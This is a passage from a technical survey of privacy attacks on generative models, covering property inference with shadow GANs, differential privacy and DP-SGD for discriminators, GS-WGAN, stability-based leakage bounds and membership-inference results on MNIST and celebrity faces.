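Much of the error comes from the classifier. The age classifier was right only about 80% of the time. If it erred equally on both groups, it would report 38% for a true share of 30%, because it would mislabel more images from the larger group. In another test, a gender classifier trained on a different photo collection reported 56% men in a training set of Asian faces that was 30% male. The attack estimated 59%, reproducing the classifier's mistake almost exactly. Zhou and colleagues used the raw figure, but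 an attacker who has measured the classifier's error rates could solve for the true share.

### Shadow GANs and chosen codes

With few samples, most of the error in estimating the share of men comes from chance. If a generator produces exactly half men, the share in four random samples will miss 50% by about 19 points on average. For one set of GANs trained on half-male data, the measured error with four samples was 17.8 points. With 1,024 samples, chance would account for about 1.2 points, but the measured error was 3.7.

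An attacker with latent-input access can try to get by with fewer. They first train 100 shadow GANs on their own data, 20 for each possible share, so that the right answer is known for every one. Then they look for a single set of $m$ latent codes that gives the right answer on all the shadow GANs at once:

$$\min_{z_1, \dots, z_m} \sum_{k=1}^{100} L\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m f(G_k(z_i)),\; P_k\right)$$

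Here $G_k$ is a shadow GAN, $P_k$ is the true share of samples with the property in its training set, $f$ is the property classifier, and $L$ measures the error of the estimated share. Finally, the attacker sends the same latent codes to the victim GAN and classifies its outputs.

Below about 150 queries, the chosen codes usually gave a better estimate than random ones, except on CelebA. Above that, random codes did better by a growing margin. On CelebA, raising the number of chosen codes from 100 to 200 increased the error from 9.8 points to 12.6, which is no better than always answering 50%. One reason may be that separately trained GANs turn the same code into different images, so codes tuned on the shadow GANs only partly carry over.

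Controlling the latent input therefore helps an attacker much less here than in a search for one record. It is useful against a service that charges for each image or watches for heavy users, but it requires training 100 GANs. An attacker who can download 20,000 samples does not need it.

### Why generalisation doesn't help

Membership attacks exploit the difference between training records and fresh records from the same source, which shrinks as a model generalises better. The share of men is the same in both sets of records, so better generalisation doesn't hide it. At the optimum Goodfellow and colleagues described, a GAN's generated distribution equals the real one, so a training set with 30% men gives output with 30% men. A GAN that fails to learn some kinds of record may get the share wrong, so better training can make this leak more accurate. Differential privacy isn't designed to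 prevent the leak either, since one photograph among 40,000 changes the share by at most 0.0025 percentage points.

The same approach works on newer models. In *Inference Attacks Against Graph Generative Diffusion Models* (2026), the attacker generates graphs, such as molecules or social networks, and computes their average density directly, which avoids classifier errors. For language models, *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (2026) describes the sampling attack and a second attack that uses shadow models differently from Zhou and colleagues. The second attack learns a mapping from the shadow models' behaviour to the known shares in their training data, which could also correct a classifier's bias. Extracted copies of training records are a poor substitute for sampling because, as *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025) points out,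 they are usually not representative of the whole dataset.

How much this matters for privacy is disputed. Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, argues that a general property of a dataset can hardly reveal anything private about one person in it. He allows an exception for training spread across many devices, where the "dataset" on one phone may describe only its owner. His argument seems right for individuals, and Zhou and colleagues mostly describe the harm as a loss of the model owner's intellectual property. They also suggest that an auditor could use the attack to check whether a GAN was trained on a balanced dataset.

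They did link dataset properties to individuals by adding the estimated share of men to GAN-Leaks' samples-only attack, so that people of the more common sex in the training set counted as likelier members. Against a GAN trained on 2,048 faces, 30% of them men, the AUC rose from 0.52 to 0.61. But if half of the non-members were men, an attacker who ranked people only by sex, with all women above all men, would reach 0.60. The gain may therefore come almost entirely from the different shares of men in the two groups, which would not reveal whether any particular woman was in the training data.

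An owner who wants to hide a group's share of the training data can add records to change that share. When Zhou and colleagues did this to a GAN trained on digits, the estimated mix of digits moved from the original towards the padded one. They also suggest classifying the output and publishing only a selection with a different mix. That works for a published dataset or an online service, but anyone with the generator's weights can sample from it without the filter.

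## Training the discriminator with differential privacy

A GAN's training records affect the generator only through the discriminator, so limiting how much any one record can change the discriminator also limits what the generator and its samples can reveal about that record. Differential privacy guarantees this limit, and the usual way to achieve it is to train the discriminator with DP-SGD.

### What differential privacy guarantees

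Suppose $D$ is a dataset and $D'$ is the same dataset with one record added or removed. A training algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible trained models,

$$P[\mathcal{A}(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[\mathcal{A}(D') \in S] + \delta$$

The probabilities come from the randomness in training. The allowance $\delta$ is tiny, usually $10^{-5}$ in experiments on images.

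The definition limits membership inference. Let $S$ be the set of models that would lead an attacker to name a particular patient as a member. The left side is then the chance of naming the patient when they are a member (the true-positive rate), and the probability on the right is the chance of naming them when they are not (the false-positive rate). So the true-positive rate can be at most $e^\varepsilon$ times the false-positive rate, plus $\delta$. Applying the definition to the models that would not lead the attacker to name the patient gives a second limit. Ignoring $\delta$, the two limits cap the attacker's accuracy at $e^\varepsilon/(1 + e^\varepsilon)$ on a pool with equal numbers of members and non-members.

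| Epsilon | $e^\varepsilon$ | Highest possible TPR at 1% FPR | Highest possible accuracy, balanced pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 22,026 | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |

Much of the work on private image generators uses an epsilon of 10. At that level, the differential privacy guarantee rules out almost no attacks, so any protection seen in practice comes from something else.

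### How DP-SGD works

*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016) introduced the method in its current form. Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw a random batch, including each record with the same small probability.
2. Compute a separate gradient $g$ for each record and clip it to a maximum length $C$, replacing it with $g / \max(1, \|g\|/C)$.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every entry, and divide by the batch size.
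4. Move the weights along the result.

With a clipping threshold of $C = 1$, the gradient (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8), while (0.3, 0.4) stays as it is. Clipping each record's gradient before summing means that a record changes the sum by at most $C$, and noise can hide a change of that size. Ordinary training often clips too, but only after averaging the batch, so one record with a very large gradient could still set the direction of the average. A separate procedure, the accountant, adds up the privacy loss from all the steps and converts it into an epsilon.

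*Private GANs, Revisited* (Bie, Kamath and Zhang, 2023) used typical settings to train a discriminator on the 60,000 digits of MNIST, with batches of about 128, $C = 1$ and $\sigma = 1$. This allowed 450,000 discriminator steps before epsilon reached 10, so each digit was in about 960 batches. The discriminator had 1.72 million weights, so the noise added at each step had a length of about 1,300, while the summed gradients from 128 real and 128 generated images had a length of at most 256. Training still makes progress because the noise points in a new direction at every step and largely cancels out, while the useful part of the gradient accumulates.

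### Why the generator needs no noise

Any computation on the output of a differentially private algorithm preserves the privacy guarantee, as long as it doesn't use the private data again. Researchers call this property post-processing. For example, if a hospital publishes a noisy count of its patients, rounding or squaring that count reveals nothing more about any patient.

A GAN's generator step is post-processing, because it uses the discriminator but no real records. If the developer trains the discriminator with DP-SGD, the privacy guarantee covers the discriminator and extends to the generator's weights, its output for any latent code a user chooses, and every published sample. The developer could therefore release both networks.

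The condition about not going back to the data is easy to break. A GAN that generates labelled images needs a frequency for each label, and copying the frequencies from the training set would be another use of private data. *GS-WGAN* (Chen, Orekondy and Fritz, 2020) avoided this by drawing all labels equally often. Choosing the best of several saved models by comparing their images with the training set would also break the condition.

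For years, GANs trained like this produced poor images, and researchers turned to more complicated designs. Bie and colleagues attributed the poor images to the noise, which weakens the discriminator but is not added to the generator's updates. Their main remedy was to take more discriminator steps for each generator step. On MNIST at an epsilon of 10, going from 1 to 50 discriminator steps cut the FID from 205 to 18.5. A classifier trained on the generated digits then recognised 93% of real ones, up from 40%. The change does not weaken the privacy guarantee because the number of noisy discriminator steps stays the same and the generator takes fewer steps.

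With 10 discriminator steps per generator step, the images were best after only 50,000 steps, when epsilon was about 2.85. After that, the GAN began to produce near-identical 6s and 7s, so further training used more of the privacy budget and made the model worse.

Larger batches and an adaptive number of discriminator steps brought the FID down to 12.8 and the classifier's accuracy up to 95.1%, compared with 97.0% for the same GAN without privacy. Privacy still made image quality much worse on harder images such as celebrity faces, where the FID was 171 with privacy and 30 without.

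### Protecting only the generator

GS-WGAN adds noise at a different point. Its designers reasoned that a developer publishes only the generator, so only the generator needs the guarantee. They train the discriminators normally, without noise, and split the generator's gradient into two factors:

$$\nabla_{\theta_G} \mathcal{L} = \nabla_{G(z)} \mathcal{L} \cdot J_{\theta_G} G(z)$$

$\theta_G$ is the generator's weights and $\mathcal{L}$ its loss. The first factor is the direction in which each pixel of the generated image should change to raise the discriminator's score. The second, the Jacobian $J$, measures how each pixel changes with each of the generator's weights. Computing $J$ requires only the random code and the generator, so real data can enter the update only through the first factor. GS-WGAN clips that factor and adds noise to it before passing it back to the generator.

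Clipping distorts gradients less in GS-WGAN than in DP-SGD. With an ordinary GAN loss, typical gradient lengths were 12 ± 10, so a limit of 1 would remove most of a typical gradient. GS-WGAN uses a Wasserstein loss with a penalty that keeps the gradient of the loss with respect to the generated sample close to length 1, so clipping at 1 changes it little.

However, the noise must mask a larger change than in DP-SGD, where one record moves the sum by at most $C$. Removing one record could change a discriminator trained without noise enough to reverse the clipped gradient, a change of up to $2C$, for every generated image in the batch. To compensate, the method splits the data into many parts, trains a discriminator on each, and updates the generator using one randomly chosen discriminator at a time. Splitting MNIST into 1,000 parts worked well.

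At an epsilon of 10, GS-WGAN's FID on MNIST was 61, compared with 179 for an earlier GAN trained with DP-SGD. Bie and colleagues later reached 12.8 with DP-SGD, better than GS-WGAN's score.

The owner can't safely release GS-WGAN's discriminators because they are trained without differential privacy. When the data is split into 1,000 parts, each discriminator trains on only 60 digits and can memorise them. An attacker who obtained one could rank records by its score to guess which were in the training data, as with any non-private discriminator. The generator's privacy guarantee would still hold, but the training records would be exposed anyway. DP-SGD is a better choice for a developer who expects to share the whole model or can't be sure of deleting the discriminators.

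### Why a VAE has no such shortcut

*A Unified View of Differentially Private Deep Generative Modeling* (2023) classifies private generators by where they put the "privacy barrier", the point beyond which everything is protected. In a GAN, the barrier can go anywhere between the real data and the generator, since real data reach the generator only in the backward pass. In a VAE, real data reach the decoder in both the forward and backward passes, because its input and its target both come from a real record.

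GS-WGAN's method of adding noise to only one factor of the generator's gradient would not protect a VAE. The other factor, the generator's Jacobian, contains no real data in a GAN because the input code is random noise. In a VAE, the code summarizes a patient's record, so the Jacobian also depends on the patient and could leak information about them. The noise therefore has to go into the update of the decoder's weights.

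Training the encoder without noise and then deleting it would not be a simple solution either, because removing one patient would change the encoder and therefore the codes of all the other patients. Clipping each record's gradient would then no longer limit that patient's total influence to $C$. The usual approach is to train both networks with DP-SGD or a variant, as Bernau and colleagues did with their face VAEs.

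### Bounding the attacker's advantage

Sebag and colleagues asked in September 2025 whether two private models with the same epsilon leak equally. They compared GANs with diffusion models and argued that GANs are safer by design. Their argument relies on uniform stability. A training algorithm is $\beta$-uniformly stable if removing any one training record changes the model's loss on any record by at most $\beta$. *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) had used this property to explain why ordinary gradient training generalises.

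The quantity to bound is the attacker's advantage, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. For a GAN whose attacker ranks records by the discriminator's logit, the derivation has four steps:

1. **From one record to the weights.** The record is in a batch of $b$ out of $m$ records with probability $b/m$, and when it is, it changes the average clipped gradient by at most $C/b$. The expected change per step is therefore at most $C/m$. After $T$ steps with learning rate $\alpha$, the weights have moved by at most $C\alpha T/m$ on average.
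2. **From the weights to the loss.** If the loss changes by at most $L$ for each unit of movement in the weights, then $\beta \le LC\alpha T/m$. The published bound is twice this, $\beta \le 2LC\alpha T/m$.
3. **From the loss to the score.** For a real record with logit $s$, the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-s})$. A change of $\beta$ in the loss changes the logit by at most $L_s\beta$, where $L_s = e^u/(e^u - 1)$ and $u$ is the smallest loss the discriminator gives to any record.
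4. **From the score to the decision.** The attacker's verdict can change only if the logit is within $L_s\beta$ of the threshold, an interval of width $2L_s\beta$. If the density of the scores is at most $Q$ everywhere, the share of records in that interval is at most $2QL_s\beta$.

The result is

$$\text{advantage} \le 2QL_s\beta$$

An advantage can't exceed 1, so the bound is informative only when its right side is below 1. To see when that happens, we can take $C = 1$ and $T = 450{,}000$, which match Bie and colleagues' training, and the invented values $\alpha = 0.0002$, $L = 10$ and $Q = 0.4$.

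| Training records | Smallest loss | $L_s$ | $\beta$ | Bound on the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 6,000 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 2,000 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 (no information) |
| 60,000 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.03 | 2.4 (no information) |

In the third row, the bound is uninformative for a hospital with 2,000 patients. In the last row, it is uninformative despite the large dataset because the discriminator scores at least one real record at 0.99. Overfitted discriminators typically give such confident scores, so the bound stops being useful where leakage is most likely.

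### What the bound leaves out

The noise level doesn't appear in the bound because Sebag and colleagues compare two training runs that use the same batches and the same noise, so the noise cancels. A discriminator trained with clipping but no noise would get the same bound, although it has no differential privacy. If the two runs draw separate noise, an extra term of about $\alpha\sigma\sqrt{T}$ appears, and more noise makes the bound worse. The bound therefore can't explain why attacks weaken as epsilon falls.

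The first step also has a gap. The proof assumes that the two runs make identical updates whenever the removed record is not in the batch. But once their weights differ, the same record gives a different gradient in each run, so the runs can drift apart on every step. Hardt and colleagues point this out and show that the drift is harmless for convex losses (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys) when the steps are small. For non-convex losses, which neural networks have, their theorem requires step sizes that shrink over time and gives a different bound.

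### The MNIST experiment

Sebag and colleagues also measured the leakage. They split MNIST into two halves, trained the victim model on part of one half, and used the rest of that half as non-members. On the other half they trained 20 shadow models with the victim's architecture and settings, each on a different random split. They used the scores of these models to learn how to tell members from non-members, then applied this to the victim.

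The attack score was the discriminator's logit for GANs and the error in predicting the noise added to an image for diffusion models. The GANs followed Bie and colleagues' recipe in two versions, one with a fixed number of discriminator steps per generator step and one that adapts the number to the discriminator's performance. Each cell gives the attack's AUC, then the FID.

| Epsilon | GAN, fixed steps | GAN, adaptive steps | Diffusion model |
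|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 0.74, 5.1 | – | 0.75, 3.1 |
| 10 | 0.53, 39.7 | 0.51, 18.6 | 0.60, 14.1 |
| 5 | 0.50, 101.8 | 0.49, 34.1 | 0.55, 30.2 |
| 1 | 0.49, 183.2 | 0.48, 73.2 | 0.52, 72.9 |

The GANs and diffusion models leaked equally when trained without differential privacy. Differential privacy brought the attack on the GANs close to random guessing even at an epsilon of 10, while the diffusion models still leaked a little at an epsilon of 5.

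### Whether GANs are inherently safer

Poor image quality doesn't explain the whole gap in AUC between the GANs and the diffusion model. It may explain some of it, because a generator that has learned little about its training data can't leak much, and the fixed-step GAN had an FID of 102 at an epsilon of 5, compared with 30 for the diffusion model. But the adaptive GAN nearly matched the diffusion model's image quality at epsilons of 5 and 1 and still had a lower AUC.

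Sebag and colleagues attacked the GANs with a classifier trained on raw logits, but they used the likelihood-ratio attack on the diffusion models. That attack is stronger and compares how probable a score is for members and non-members of the training set. Part of the gap between the GANs and the diffusion models could therefore come from the difference in attacks. Running the likelihood-ratio attack on the discriminators as well would settle this.

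The theory doesn't help much because it compares upper bounds. If one model leaks at most 0.3 and another at most 0.9, either could leak more. The diffusion model's bound is higher mainly because its training loss gives very large weights to images with little noise. But the attack score in the theory leaves those weights out, and clipping limits each record's influence on the network whatever its weight in the loss. One could bound the change in the score directly from the change in the network's weights, which would remove the large loss weights from the comparison.

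The evidence is also narrow. Although the abstract describes results "across datasets", all the experiments used MNIST, whose small, simple digits are much easier to learn privately than faces or scans. The AUCs are reported without any measure of how much they vary between training runs, and that variation could account for the difference of 0.03 at an epsilon of 1.

Sebag and colleagues call their attacks black-box because the attacker has no weights, gradients or training data. But to attack a GAN, the attacker must run each candidate record through the victim's discriminator, which someone who downloads only the generator can't do. The attack on the diffusion model targets the network that generates the images, so anyone who releases the model releases that network. In practice, this may favour GANs more than the table suggests, because a developer can withhold the discriminator. The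 experiment didn't include an attack on the private GAN's generator or samples.

### Tiny noise in GAN-Leaks

Chen and colleagues had already tested DP-SGD as a defence in GAN-Leaks, on a PGGAN trained on celebrity faces. They clipped gradients to length 1, about the average. The highest noise scale that kept the faces good was 0.0001, which gives an epsilon above ten billion. Training took ten times as long, and the images got worse by FID. They did not test it on the other models because the loss of quality was unacceptable.

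The attacks' AUC still fell, from 0.54 to 0.53 for an attacker with samples, from 0.58 to 0.56 with latent-input access, and from 0.68 to 0.59 with the generator's weights. Such tiny noise can't hide much, so clipping probably caused most of the drop by shrinking the largest gradients, which tend to come from unusual records. Bernau and colleagues saw a similar effect in VAEs.

The benefit depended on the size of the training set. These are uncalibrated AUCs for the attack on the generator's weights.

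| Training photographs | Without DP-SGD | With DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 1,024 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 2,048 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| 4,096 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

With 512 photographs, where people most need protection, the attack remained nearly perfect. An epsilon low enough to give a meaningful guarantee would have prevented this. At an epsilon of 1, no attack can be right more than about 73% of the time on a pool split evenly between members and non-members, however small the dataset.

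### Why a weaker attack is not a guarantee

Without any defence, the uncalibrated attack on the same PGGAN's weights had an AUC of 0.59, and calibration raised it to 0.68. DP-SGD brought the calibrated attack back down to 0.59, so it only cancelled the gain from calibration. This result covers a single attack, and a better one might undo the protection. An epsilon of ten billion wouldn't prevent this, since it allows a model to reveal every record with certainty.

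The same caution applies to defences without differential privacy, such as Shateri and colleagues' MEGAN, because they don't limit what a different attack could find. The differential privacy bound holds for every record, including the most unusual.

*Quantifying observable privacy in differentially private generative models under black-box access* (2026) finds that attackers who have only samples from a privately trained generator often learn much less than the worst-case epsilon allows. They learn even less as the training set and the effective number of latent dimensions grow. Publishing more synthetic datasets increases leakage, but less than proportionally. These results don't change the formal guarantee. A hospital could cite such an analysis when publishing samples, but it couldn't rely on it after publishing the generator's weights, which give attackers more than samples.

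A guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. Suppose a patient has five scans in the training set and the developer set epsilon to 1 for each scan. Removing the patient means removing five records, so the factor $e^\varepsilon$ grows from 2.7 to about 148. That bound is too loose to rule out much leakage about the patient, even though each scan is well protected. Patients with the longest follow-up have the weakest protection. Fixing this requires clipping gradients and adding noise per patient instead of per scan.
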